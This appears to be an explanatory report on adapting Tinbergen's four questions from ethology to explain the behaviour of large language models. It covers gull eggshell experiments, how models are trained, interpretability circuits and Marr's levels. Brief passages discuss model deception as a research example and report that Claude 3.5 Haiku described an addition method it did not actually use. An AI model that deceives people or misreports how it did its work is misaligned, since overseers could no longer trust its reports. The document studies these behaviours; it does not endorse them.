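# Tinbergen's four questions as a framework for explaining AI system behavior

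## The four questions, and how a language model is made

Tinbergen's four questions sort the possible answers to "why does this animal do that?" The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen set them out in 1963 in the article *On aims and methods of ethology* (ethology is the biological study of behavior). The first question is about mechanism, meaning what in the animal and its surroundings produces the behavior now. The second is about development, or how the individual came to have the behavior during its life. The third is about function, the effect that explains why selection kept the behavior. The fourth is about history, the line of ancestors through which the behavior came down. Tinbergen called these causation, ontogeny, survival value and evolution, and biologists still use several sets of names. Since 2019, researchers have asked the same questions about machines.

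### Huxley's three problems and a fourth

The British biologist Julian Huxley had already named three of the four questions, causation, survival value and evolution, as major problems of biology. Konner (2021), in *Nine Levels of Explanation*, finds them worked out in Huxley's 1942 book, *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis*. Tinbergen added ontogeny. He also asked ethologists to give all four equal attention and to integrate the answers. This was a lot to ask in 1963, when ethologists worked mainly on causation and to some extent on ontogeny, according to Taborsky (2014) in *Tribute to Tinbergen*. They did not regard survival value as a subject for serious experiments, and the comparative methods for reconstructing evolution had barely been developed.

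Later biologists have also valued the scheme because it stops people from treating answers to different questions as rivals. In *Leveling with Tinbergen*, Bergman and Beehner give the example of asking whether chimpanzees eat fruit because the sweet taste is rewarding or because fruit supplies energy for survival. It is a mistake to choose between these answers. The first is about mechanism and the second is about function, so evidence for one does not count against the other.

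The same mistake turns up in print. In 2020 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth argued that men grow taller than women because male bodies take longer to produce enough estradiol, an estrogen, to close the growing ends of the long bones. On her account this made the usual story from sexual selection, in which competition between males favored larger men, seem unnecessary. Two published replies objected that hormones and sexual selection answer different questions, and Bergman and Beehner agree. They also work out what a real conflict would look like. If hormonal constraints left selection no variation to act on, the size gap between the sexes should be much the same in humans, apes and monkeys. In fact it varies enormously. Females are the larger sex in some primates, males are more than three times the size of females in others, and the differences follow the species' mating systems. So the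 evidence that bears on sexual selection comes from comparing species, and the endocrinology leaves the matter open. (Bergman and Beehner add that the comparative evidence does support another of Dunsworth's claims, that sexual selection has played a reduced role in recent human history.)

### One behavior, four answers: the gull and its eggshell

Shortly after a black-headed gull's chick hatches, a parent picks up the empty shell and carries it away from the nest. This takes the parent away from the newly hatched chick, which raises the question of what the gull gains by removing the shell.

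Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull*, tested whether a broken shell, which is white inside, gives the brood away to predators. They first showed that carrion crows and herring gulls found white eggs more readily than normal gulls' eggs, so the natural colors hide an egg to some degree. They then scattered normal eggs widely over the predators' hunting area and put an empty shell 15 centimeters from some of them. (Tinbergen's 1963 article gives the distance as 4 inches, about 10 centimeters.) The predators found the eggs with a shell nearby far more readily than the others. This "betrayal effect" fell off rapidly as the distance between egg and shell grew, as expected if carrying the shell away protects the brood.

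The evidence on egg color is weaker than the evidence on shells. *Field Experiments On the Adaptive Significance of Avian Eggshell Pigmentation* reports that the 1962 trials found no difference between white hens' eggs and hens' eggs painted to resemble gulls' eggs. Gulls' eggs painted khaki with dark speckles also fared no better than gulls' eggs painted white. Only eggs with the natural pattern fared better than white ones, so the paint presumably failed to reproduce whatever conceals a real egg. Tinbergen was cautious about such experiments in general. In passages that Taborsky quotes, he called much of the evidence on survival value incomplete because experimenters often have to work in unnatural conditions, and he named survival in the natural environment as the ultimate test. Konner also quibbles with the term "survival value", since shell removal improves the parent's reproductive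 success but does nothing for its own survival.

The question of function also applies to when the gulls remove the eggshells. Black-headed gulls delay, whereas ringed plovers and oystercatchers, which do not nest in colonies, remove their shells promptly. Tinbergen and colleagues found that other black-headed gulls prey selectively on chicks still wet from hatching. A parent that left at once to remove the shell would make its nest harder for crows to see but expose the chick to neighboring gulls, and the team concluded that the delay is itself adaptive.

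To study the mechanism, the team offered the gulls many dummies that varied in color, shape, size and distance from the nest. The gulls carried off objects of every color, but khaki (the ground color of the egg) and white drew the most responses and green drew very few. Shape also mattered, since the gulls responded more to eggshells than to cylindrical rings of the same color, and more to rings than to "angles". Stanford University's *Empty Shells* therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it names color, not shape, as the crucial clue. Very large rings frightened the gulls, which interfered with removal. The response also weakened quickly with distance from the nest.

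Weight mattered too, because a broken shell may still have a chick in it. A student project at Reed College (2006) describes how Tinbergen offered gulls blown eggs, blown eggs with flanges of broken shell glued on, open shells containing plaster or cotton wool, and open shells containing enough lead to weigh as much as a chick. The gulls removed everything except the leaded shells. A gull that had begun to lift a leaded shell stopped immediately. These tests identify the inputs that start and stop the behavior, but not the nerve cells that link those inputs to it.

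There is much less to report about development. In a pilot test, gulls that had incubated black eggs responded better to black shell dummies than normal gulls did, so experience on the nest seems to affect which objects a gull treats as shells. Tinbergen thought it harmful to call the rest of a response like this innate, because raising an animal without one particular experience excludes only one of many environmental influences.

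Answering the question of history requires comparing species. *Eggshell Removal By Laughing Gulls* reports that most members of the gull and tern family tend to remove eggshells, but kittiwakes, Sandwich terns and royal terns are exceptions. The simplest reading is that an ancestor of the family already removed shells and a few descendants lost the habit. Kittiwakes typically nest on cliffs, where fewer predators can reach them. Plovers and oystercatchers, which are outside the gull family, also remove shells, so the habit is either older than the family or arose more than once. Tinbergen wanted comparative methods to distinguish between these explanations, common descent and convergent evolution.

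### Mayr's distinction and the two-by-two table

Most students now learn the four questions from a table that Tinbergen did not draw. The table relies on the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, which the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made famous. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had begun its migration on the night of August 25, and he listed four legitimate causes. The bird would starve if it wintered there. It had evolved genes that made it migrate in response to certain stimuli. The shortening days had acted on its physiology, and northerly winds had brought cold air that day. Mayr called the day length and the cold air proximate causes, and the food supply and the genes ultimate causes.

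As the terms are now used, a proximate explanation appeals to how the individual works and develops, and an ultimate explanation appeals to selection and ancestry. Taborsky dates the separation to J. R. Baker in 1938 and finds it in Tinbergen's 1951 textbook, so Mayr did not invent the pair of terms. The vocabulary has caused trouble. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, notes that Mayr called the study of mechanisms "functional biology", although the study of what a trait is for belongs on the evolutionary side. Mayr later recommended "evolutionary" in place of "ultimate" because of what people read into "ultimate".

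The table crosses Mayr's distinction with another one, between the present state of a behavior and the sequence of events that led to it. Bergman and Beehner stress that Tinbergen made no attempt to organize the four questions in his article, so both axes are the work of later writers. For the gull it looks like this:

| | Present state | Historical sequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximate** | Mechanism: a light, shell-like object in khaki or white near the nest sets off removal | Development: the color of the eggs a gull has incubated affects which shells it removes |
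| **Ultimate** | Function: predators find a brood less easily with no shell beside it | History: most gulls and terns remove shells, and kittiwakes do not |

### Objections from biologists

Taborsky thinks that separating the four questions rests on a logical error. He argues that understanding how a behavior develops requires asking both what causes each change and what the change does for survival. Survival value also helps drive evolution, so it can hardly be an alternative to evolution. Tinbergen had seen the problem and called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical". In his own table, Taborsky keeps the proximate and ultimate columns but replaces the rows with phenotype (an organism's traits) and genotype (its genes). The four cells are fitness effects, underlying machinery, evolution, and the interaction between genes and environment. Development no longer has a cell because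 all four analyses apply to a chick as much as to an adult.

Taborsky grants that such tables help researchers place their methods, but he worries that the boxes will look like divisions in nature. He seems right, but the questions are still useful in practice, because two questions can overlap in subject matter and still need different evidence. For example, counting the dummies that a gull carries away can't establish whether crows find nests by their shells.

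In another line of criticism, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) question in *Cause and effect in biology revisited* whether Mayr's dichotomy between proximate and ultimate causes is still useful, given debates over development, cooperation and niche construction (the ways in which organisms alter the environments that then select among them). If what an animal acquires in its lifetime can change the selection on its descendants, proximate causes feed back into ultimate ones. Konner replies that Mayr knew this. Mayr described a tree-dwelling bird that starts feeding on the ground and so puts its descendants under selection for stronger legs and a stronger bill for digging. The new habit begins the process, but the legs and bill still change through selection. Konner also cites John Alcock and Paul Sherman, who argued in 1994 that the vast majority of hypotheses about behavior are clearly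 either proximate or ultimate.

In 2013, for the article's fiftieth anniversary, Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland restated the questions in everyday words, asking of a trait how it works, how it developed, how it evolved and what it is for. In the question about function, they replaced "survival value" with "current utility" because a trait's present use can differ from its original function, and describing that use as "utility" doesn't assume anything about how it arose. Nesse objected that current utility is too broad, since noses are currently useful for holding up eyeglasses. Both sides have a point, because "function" can mean either what a behavior does now or the effect for which selection kept it. The predation experiments measured a present effect of shell removal. The claim that selection kept the behavior because of that effect is a good inference, but it is still an inference.

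The biologists Bergman and Beehner would reduce the four questions to two, one about causes and one about consequences. They count mechanism, development and ancestry as causes because all three come before an instance of a behavior and differ only in how far back one looks. The effects on survival and reproduction come after it, so they are consequences. Bergman and Beehner found nearly the same scheme in a note that Tinbergen published in 1972. They object that his 1963 article uses "evolution" to mean both the succession of forms and the selection that steered it.

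Bergman and Beehner illustrate the difference with a pile of stones that a series of sieves has sorted by size. Someone who asks why a stone in the pile is the size it is could want to know how breakage and erosion shaped that stone, or how the mesh let only stones of that size into the pile. The mesh did not shape any stone, and in their view natural selection likewise sorts traits without making them. They acknowledge that the comparison works for a single round of sorting but is harder to maintain over many generations, because each generation's variation arises among the survivors of the last.

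Konner instead proposes nine levels. He divides ultimate causes into ancestry, adaptive value and the genome. Development becomes an intermediate group, made up of maturation, the effects of sensitive periods early in life, and routine effects of the environment. The proximate causes are hormones and metabolism, neural circuits, and the stimulus that triggers the behavior. This finer division usefully separates a warbler's slow hormonal response to shortening days from the cold wind that triggers its departure. But it also creates new borderline cases, and Konner admits that his placement of the genome is somewhat arbitrary. *An "Eight Perspectives" framework to describe complex psychobehavioral phenomena* (2026) expands the four questions to eight. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) suggests its own refinement of the function question, but still describes the fourfold scheme as the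 standard analytical tool in evolutionary anthropology and behavioral ecology.

### How a language model is made

Applying these questions to an AI system requires some idea of how it is made. This report mainly considers large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

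The weights are the numbers in the network that training adjusts and that determine how it responds to a given input. A large model has billions of weights or more. Engineers choose the network's layout and write the training procedure, but they do not set the weights by hand. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them in small steps. So the people who built a model may still have to study its behavior or analyze its internals to find out why it does something.

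Training needs a training objective, a quantity to push down (a loss) or up (a reward). In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The loss on each token is

loss = −log(p),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The training software then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and it moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

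new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss).

In practice, the software averages the loss over a batch of text before each step and repeats this for many batches, often totaling trillions of tokens. The formula has no term for grammar, facts or politeness. If the network learns any of these in pre-training, it does so because they help it predict the next token.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower data or on feedback. In the simplest version, they collect examples of good replies and train the model on them with the same loss as before.

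Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs no example of the right reply. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights so that outputs with higher reward become more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code, or from a second network trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. In the second case, the reward reflects a predicted preference, which can differ from what people would say on reflection and from what is true.

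The weights normally stay fixed after training. A user's messages change the model's input, and so its output, but they do not change the weights unless the developer later trains on them. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Researchers who have a checkpoint can run the model as it was at that point and compare its replies with the finished model's replies to the same prompts. Developers can also start further training from a checkpoint, so several quite different models may come from a single pre-trained one.

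## How researchers have applied the questions to machines

In 2019, Rahwan, Cebrian and 21 colleagues from fields including robotics, economics and evolutionary anthropology proposed a science of machine behavior in the *Nature* paper *Machine behaviour*. They observed that most of the people studying AI systems had also built them. Builders usually check that a system does its intended task, often by scoring it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). They have less reason to study what else the system does once it is trading shares or driving through a city. Rahwan and colleagues adapted Tinbergen's four questions to organize the new field. Other writers have since produced their own versions, which mostly agree about mechanism and development but disagree about function and history.

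### The 2019 version

The *Nature* article appeared more than three years before ChatGPT, so its examples are mostly trading programs, driverless cars and recommendation systems. Rahwan and colleagues count a machine's surroundings as part of its mechanism. A driverless car changes lanes partly because of its driving policy, but also because of how accurately it detects other vehicles and how quickly its steering responds.

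Development covers how a machine acquires a behavior, starting with design choices such as the network's layout or the size of its training steps. The examples that engineers choose for training and the labels that people put on them also affect what the machine learns. A machine can then acquire behavior from its own experience. For instance, a trading agent that learns to maximize long-term profit may pick up peculiar short-term strategies from its past trades and the market's response to them. Rahwan and colleagues also include upgrades that engineers send to machines already in use, although these upgrades have no close counterpart in an animal's life.

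Function was harder to translate because in biology it depends on how a behavior affects reproduction, and machines don't reproduce. Rahwan and colleagues look at copying instead. When developers change companies, they may take a successful trading strategy with them, and rivals can work it out by watching the trades. A behavior's function is then whatever consequence in its present environment makes it persist, such as its appeal to users or to a company.

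A machine's behavior can spread because it helps the organization behind the machine succeed, even though the behavior may be bad for other people. A social media site may go out of business if it doesn't maximize engagement, but maximizing it may leave users in filter bubbles, where they mostly see views they already hold. Similarly, a driverless car may sell badly if it doesn't put its own passengers first.

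Rahwan and colleagues call the fourth question "evolution", and their main idea is path dependence, meaning that early choices shape later ones. Humans no longer use their hands for swimming, but the hand's internal structure still reflects its origin in the fin of a bony fish. Likewise, an algorithm may attend to some features of its input because those features mattered in early successful applications. But machines inherit behavior differently from animals. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, whereas one software update can change the behavior of millions of cars at once. Developers can also share code and training data openly, though patents or privacy laws can prevent copying.

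This version does not clearly separate function from history. Rahwan and colleagues discuss incentives and market forces in their section on function, but their summary grid lists them under evolution. Bergman and Beehner's complaint about Tinbergen's own use of "evolution" also applies here. If selection belongs to both questions, an explanation such as "the market rewarded it" could answer either.

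The 2019 article also applies each question at three scales: a single machine, a group of machines, and machines together with people. The larger scales matter for events such as flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in market prices. Many trading programs reacting to one another can cause a crash, so someone who studied only one program would miss the interaction that produced it.

### Two versions for interpretability research

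Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) reworded the 2019 questions for this field. Their mechanism question is narrower, covering only the internal mechanism that makes the machine behave as it does. Their function question is broader because it covers the machine's purpose or consequences, so it can be about the whole machine, while the 2019 question is about one behavior.

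He and colleagues also place in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, under development because it happens during the machine's "lifetime". It fits better under mechanism, because the examples are part of the present input, like the shell in front of the gull. A gull's experience with black eggs still affects its later responses, whereas a language model carries nothing from the examples into its next conversation unless the software supplies them again.

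Another version, a guide for newcomers to interpretability, ties the questions to the training loss. To find a behavior's function, a researcher asks how the behavior affects the loss on the training text and which pattern in that text it imitates. The guide compares a language model to a butterfly that looks like a leaf, so finding the pattern is like working out exactly what the leaf looks like. The guide replaces the question about history with one about the corresponding behavior in related models, which may be larger, smaller or slightly different in design.

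The simplest translation needs only four terms: internals, training, objective and lineage. The table sets it beside the other three.

| Question | Rahwan and colleagues | He and colleagues | Loss-based version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | The algorithm, and the environment that triggers and shapes the behavior | The internal mechanism that causes the behavior | The internal implementation, and the features of the prompt that trigger it | Internals |
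| **Development** | Engineering, training data and the machine's own experience | Engineering methods, and changes during the machine's "lifetime" | The course of training, and the data needed for the behavior to appear | Training |
| **Function** | Consequences in the present environment that make the behavior persist | The machine's purpose or consequences, and why some features of models win out over others | The behavior's effect on training loss, and the pattern in text that it imitates | Training objective |
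| **History** | Incentives, market forces and path dependence | Incentives and trends that shaped the dominant models | Comparison with related models | Lineage |

The entries for mechanism differ mainly in how much of the system's surroundings they include. A researcher using any of them would do similar work, changing the input or the network's internals and observing how the output changes.

Development is also largely the same across the versions, but its boundaries differ. Suppose a behavior appears only in networks with a certain layout. Rahwan and colleagues would put that fact under development because engineers chose the layout, as would He and colleagues. In the loss-based version, it belongs under the comparison of related models, which replaces history in that version.

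### What is repetition for?

The disagreement about function is easiest to see with a simple behavior such as repeating text. The loss-based guide gives an example from text-ada-001, a small model that OpenAI offered in the early 2020s. Given the words "This is a sentence" joined by ampersands, the model wrote the last three words over and over.

The plain version treats the training objective as the function, so the model repeats text because doing so helps it predict the next token. This explanation is plausible for repetition in general. Suppose a news story has already mentioned an unusual surname. When the name comes up again, a network that doesn't use the earlier mention might give it a probability of 0.001, for a loss of about 6.9, while one that copies from earlier in the story might give it 0.5, for a loss of about 0.7. But the plain version explains every behavior that pre-training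 produces in the same way, including the useless ones.

The loss-based version of the question is what this particular behavior contributes to lowering the loss. Copying a surname imitates a real pattern, since writers repeat names. The loop of ampersands looks more like a side effect, since it probably doesn't imitate anything common on the internet. The prompt is so unlike the training text that it gives the network little information for predicting what comes next, so the network defaults to copying, which usually lowers the loss.

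Side effects of this kind are to be expected, because a network has limited capacity and training tends to devote more of it to common patterns. A rule that works well for a common pattern can then work badly on a rare input that resembles it. So the loop may have no function, even though copying in general does.

The 2019 definition concerns whether repetition makes people keep or copy the model, not whether it lowers the loss. Customers want a model that can quote a contract accurately or reuse a variable name in code, so accurate copying helps a model spread. Endless loops annoy people, and developers have good reason to remove them. If a loop survives, it does so despite its consequences. The wording of He and colleagues leads to a similar answer, although asking about the machine's purpose makes it easy to overlook the loop itself.

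These answers also need different evidence. A researcher could test the loss-based answer by switching off the parts of the network that copy text and measuring how much the loss rises on ordinary writing. To test the 2019 answer, a researcher would need to find out which models developers and customers kept, and why. Two people could therefore agree about all the facts and still disagree about what repetition is for. They can avoid this by saying which effect they mean. Philosophical theories of function also differ over which effects count as a thing's function.

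### Comparing models without a common ancestor

The answers about history differ just as much. To explain the looping model, researchers using the 2019 version would ask why developers came to favor neural networks that predict text. Those using the plain version would ask whether the model's parent (the earlier model from which developers trained it) also looped, and researchers can now measure some of these lineages. Those using the loss-based version would ask whether larger and smaller models loop on the same prompt.

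This last approach resembles the biologists' comparison of gulls and kittiwakes, but it doesn't establish ancestry. If developers train two models from separate random weights, neither descends from the other. Both may loop because they learned from similar text with the same objective, which a biologist would call convergence. Researchers can't distinguish convergence from inheritance unless they also consider descent.

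Comparing models is still useful, and in one way it works better than comparing species, because developers can train a series of models that differ only in size and see whether the looping fades in the larger ones. Biologists can't make a series of gulls that differ in only one respect. But this kind of experiment shows which training conditions produce the behavior, so it mostly answers the question about development.

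### Marr's three levels

Researchers who study minds and brains often use a different scheme, the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis for systems that process information. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and representations the system uses. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

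He and his colleagues illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal numerals, adding the last digits first and carrying when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, either mechanical parts or silicon circuits could carry out the same steps.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. It puts the training objective at the computational level, because the objective is one of the few things about a model that people understand well. The objective also lets researchers predict that a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. The paper cites a test by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list.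 It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may not show such a large gap, but the example shows how a training objective can explain an otherwise strange error.

At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues use errors to infer how a model does a task. Models that take images as input can easily find an object that stands out by a single feature. They do worse when only a combination of features, such as color and shape, identifies it, and worse still as the number of other objects grows. People show the same pattern, which suggests that both process many objects at once and mix up their features. At the implementation level, researchers study artificial neurons and the connections between them. Ku and colleagues note that the distinction between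 procedure and implementation is less clear in neural networks.

The two schemes overlap only in part:

| What someone might want to know | Marr's levels | Tinbergen's questions |
|---|---|---|
| What problem the system solves, and the ideal solution | Computational | Partly function |
| What steps and representations it uses | Algorithmic | Mechanism |
| Which parts carry out the steps | Implementation | Mechanism |
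| How the system came to have the behavior | No level | Development |
| Which effect explains why the behavior was kept | Partly computational | Function |
| Which ancestors the behavior came from | No level | History |

Marr's scheme separates a mechanism's procedure from the parts that carry it out, while Tinbergen's covers both with a single question. The separation is useful because two networks could follow the same procedure with different parts, or behave alike while following different procedures.

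Marr's computational level is close to the question of function, but not the same. Saying that a cash register adds numbers describes what it computes. To explain why cash registers became common, we also need to know that shopkeepers bought them because they saved time and prevented mistakes. Psychologists have tried to combine Marr's levels with Tinbergen's questions, but He and colleagues say there is no direct link between the two.

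They also point out that neuroscientists have to work out what a brain region's objective might be, whereas the builders of an artificial network wrote its objective down. But a large model's abilities go well beyond the task in its objective, so the objective doesn't settle what each behavior is for, and He and colleagues still think it makes sense to describe those abilities separately.

None of Marr's three levels covers how a model acquired a behavior in training or which earlier model it was built from. In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Ku and colleagues discuss ways to go beyond the three levels. Two proposals are to separate a system's algorithms from the cognitive architecture that runs them, and to ask which procedure would be best for a system with limited resources. Neither adds a level for training or ancestry. The researchers do ask about learning within the levels,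 for example how representations change as a system learns. But that treats learning as one more process to analyze, and the levels still don't separate how a behavior arose from how it works now.

The omission matters for a behavior like deception, which He and colleagues use as their main example. At the computational level, they ask what role deception plays in the model's overall behavior and what would count as success. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the truth and how it combines this with an intention to deceive. At the implementation level, they ask which circuits are responsible. Someone could answer all these questions without knowing whether the deception came from the pre-training text or from later rewards, or whether the parent model already deceived people. A developer who wanted to prevent it in the next model would need to know both.

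### Ethology without the four questions

Some researchers have borrowed ethology's emphasis on observation without using the four questions. Quentin Feuillade--Montixi began a research agenda called *Large Language Model Ethology* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. The *Preface to the Sequence on LLM Psychology* compares interpretability to neuroscience and argues that the field also needs a counterpart to psychology, which would start from a model's behavior. The main post, *Studying The Alien Mind* (2023), develops this approach.

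Language models are in some ways easier to study like this than animals. A researcher who gets a strange reply can restore the exact conversation, change one phrase and run the model again, whereas a gull may remember the previous trial. Feuillade--Montixi published three posts on this agenda, then held back about 80% of the planned material because it wasn't good enough, and later promised new posts based on work from 2024 and 2025.

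Other works use Tinbergen's ideas only briefly. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) calls the four questions very promising candidates for the perspectives needed to explain intelligence, but leaves the details to later debate. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) borrows the word "ontogeny" for how a model's behavior forms during training. It suggests that studying this process could help developers notice the precursors of unsafe behavior and intervene before training ends.

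Researchers still rarely apply Tinbergen's questions directly to machines. At least two works from 2026 cite his 1963 article, but neither offers a new way to apply all four. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) mentions the questions in a short history of behavioral science. It mainly argues that scores can hide differences in behavior. In one of its examples, researchers restricted a robot controller so that it could only switch its motors fully on or fully off. The controller scored as well as conventional ones on standard simulated tasks, but driving real motors this way can damage them.

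The other work, *Is this machine playing?* (2026), cites Tinbergen for the practice of watching an unfamiliar species before testing it. The researchers left 13 AI agents, all called Eko, on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents started from identical conditions, and their prompts set no particular goal. The researchers used the recordings to compile an ethogram, a catalog of an animal's recurring behaviors.

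The researchers studying Eko had one advantage over ethologists, because Eko reasons in English and sometimes declares goals for itself. *Is this machine playing?* treats these statements as part of the behavior it records. This seems right, since the reason an agent gives for an action is another output that needs explaining, and it may not describe the computation that produced the action.

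## Mechanism: what inside a model produces the behavior

To explain the mechanism of a behavior, a researcher has to find the input that triggers it and the internal steps that turn this input into the output, then change one of those steps and check that the behavior changes as expected. With the gulls, Tinbergen's team identified the inputs but not the internal steps. The internal steps are easier to study in language models because researchers can record every number the network computes.

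A part of the network can be active during a behavior without contributing to it, so recording activity alone can't show which parts produce the behavior. A car's speedometer needle rises whenever the car speeds up, but holding the needle still wouldn't slow the car. Researchers therefore intervene on the network to find out which parts contribute.

### From activations to a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers that every layer uses and adds to. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks of artificial neurons process the information at each token. After the last layer, the network turns the list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

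Researchers start by recording activations, the values a model's components take for a particular input. Activations are hard to interpret because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

The next step is to find features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this by training a second network to reproduce the output of a model's neuron blocks. Its training loss has two parts:

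loss = reconstruction error + penalty for active features.

The penalty keeps most features inactive at any moment, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest version had 30 million features. The researchers label a feature by examining the texts on which it is active, so the labels depend partly on judgment.

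They then trace a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. For a single prompt, the software calculates how much each active feature contributed to each later feature:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The software removes the least important ones, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of 10 and lowers the share of the behavior that is explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

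The resulting graph describes the substitute network, which may reach the same output by a different route, so the last step is to intervene on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

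### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the 6 and the 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead gets the right answer, 95, by estimating roughly how large the sum is and, in parallel, working out the last digit.

On the path for size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. These labels are approximate, since each feature responds to a range of numbers. On the path for the last digit, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "lookup-table" feature, which responds to this pair of endings and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

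To label the features, the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They tested the circuit by setting groups of features to the opposite of their normal values, which is a stronger change than switching them off. Suppressing the features for either number's last digit disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size had the reverse effect. These results support the claim that the model uses separate paths.

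The evidence for the details is weaker. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12. The model answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues also prompted the model to explain how it got 95. Its output described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced the circuit that produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before, so the model had used a different method from the one it described.

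Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights, and nothing required its explanation to match its method. So a model's account of how it did something doesn't establish the mechanism.

### The indirect-object circuit

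Researchers traced circuits in language models before they had features like these. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences. The difference was 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

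The team worked backward from the output. They ran the model on one of these sentences but replaced a head's contribution to a later component with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" fell sharply, that connection mattered. In this way they found a circuit of 26 heads, whose main parts carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
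2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

To check whether this was the whole mechanism, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit gap. But a circuit can match the model's output while missing parts that the model also uses, so they also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike.

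The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or every head of one type, but failed when they searched for the sets that would cause the greatest disagreement between the circuit and the model. In the worst case, the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit gap. A smaller circuit that left out two of the seven types of head matched the intact model more closely than the full circuit did, but did worse when the researchers removed random sets of heads. Matching the model's output is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is complete.

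When researchers disabled all the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. More generally, if removing a component leaves a behavior unchanged, that component may still have been producing the behavior before others compensated for its removal.

The circuit helped the team find a weakness. If the model detects the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John". The team admits that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

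Researchers still use this task. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the prompts right, which is lower than the 2022 figure, apparently because the two papers score success differently. The circuit is now so well known that newer models can describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main parts but credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Wang's team from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. A famous circuit is a poor test of whether an AI system can discover mechanisms, because the system may remember the published answer.

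### What the methods could do by 2026

By 2025, feature methods worked on commercial models, but not reliably. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their method also takes the behavior of the attention heads as given, so it can show which information moved from one token to another, but not why the heads moved it.

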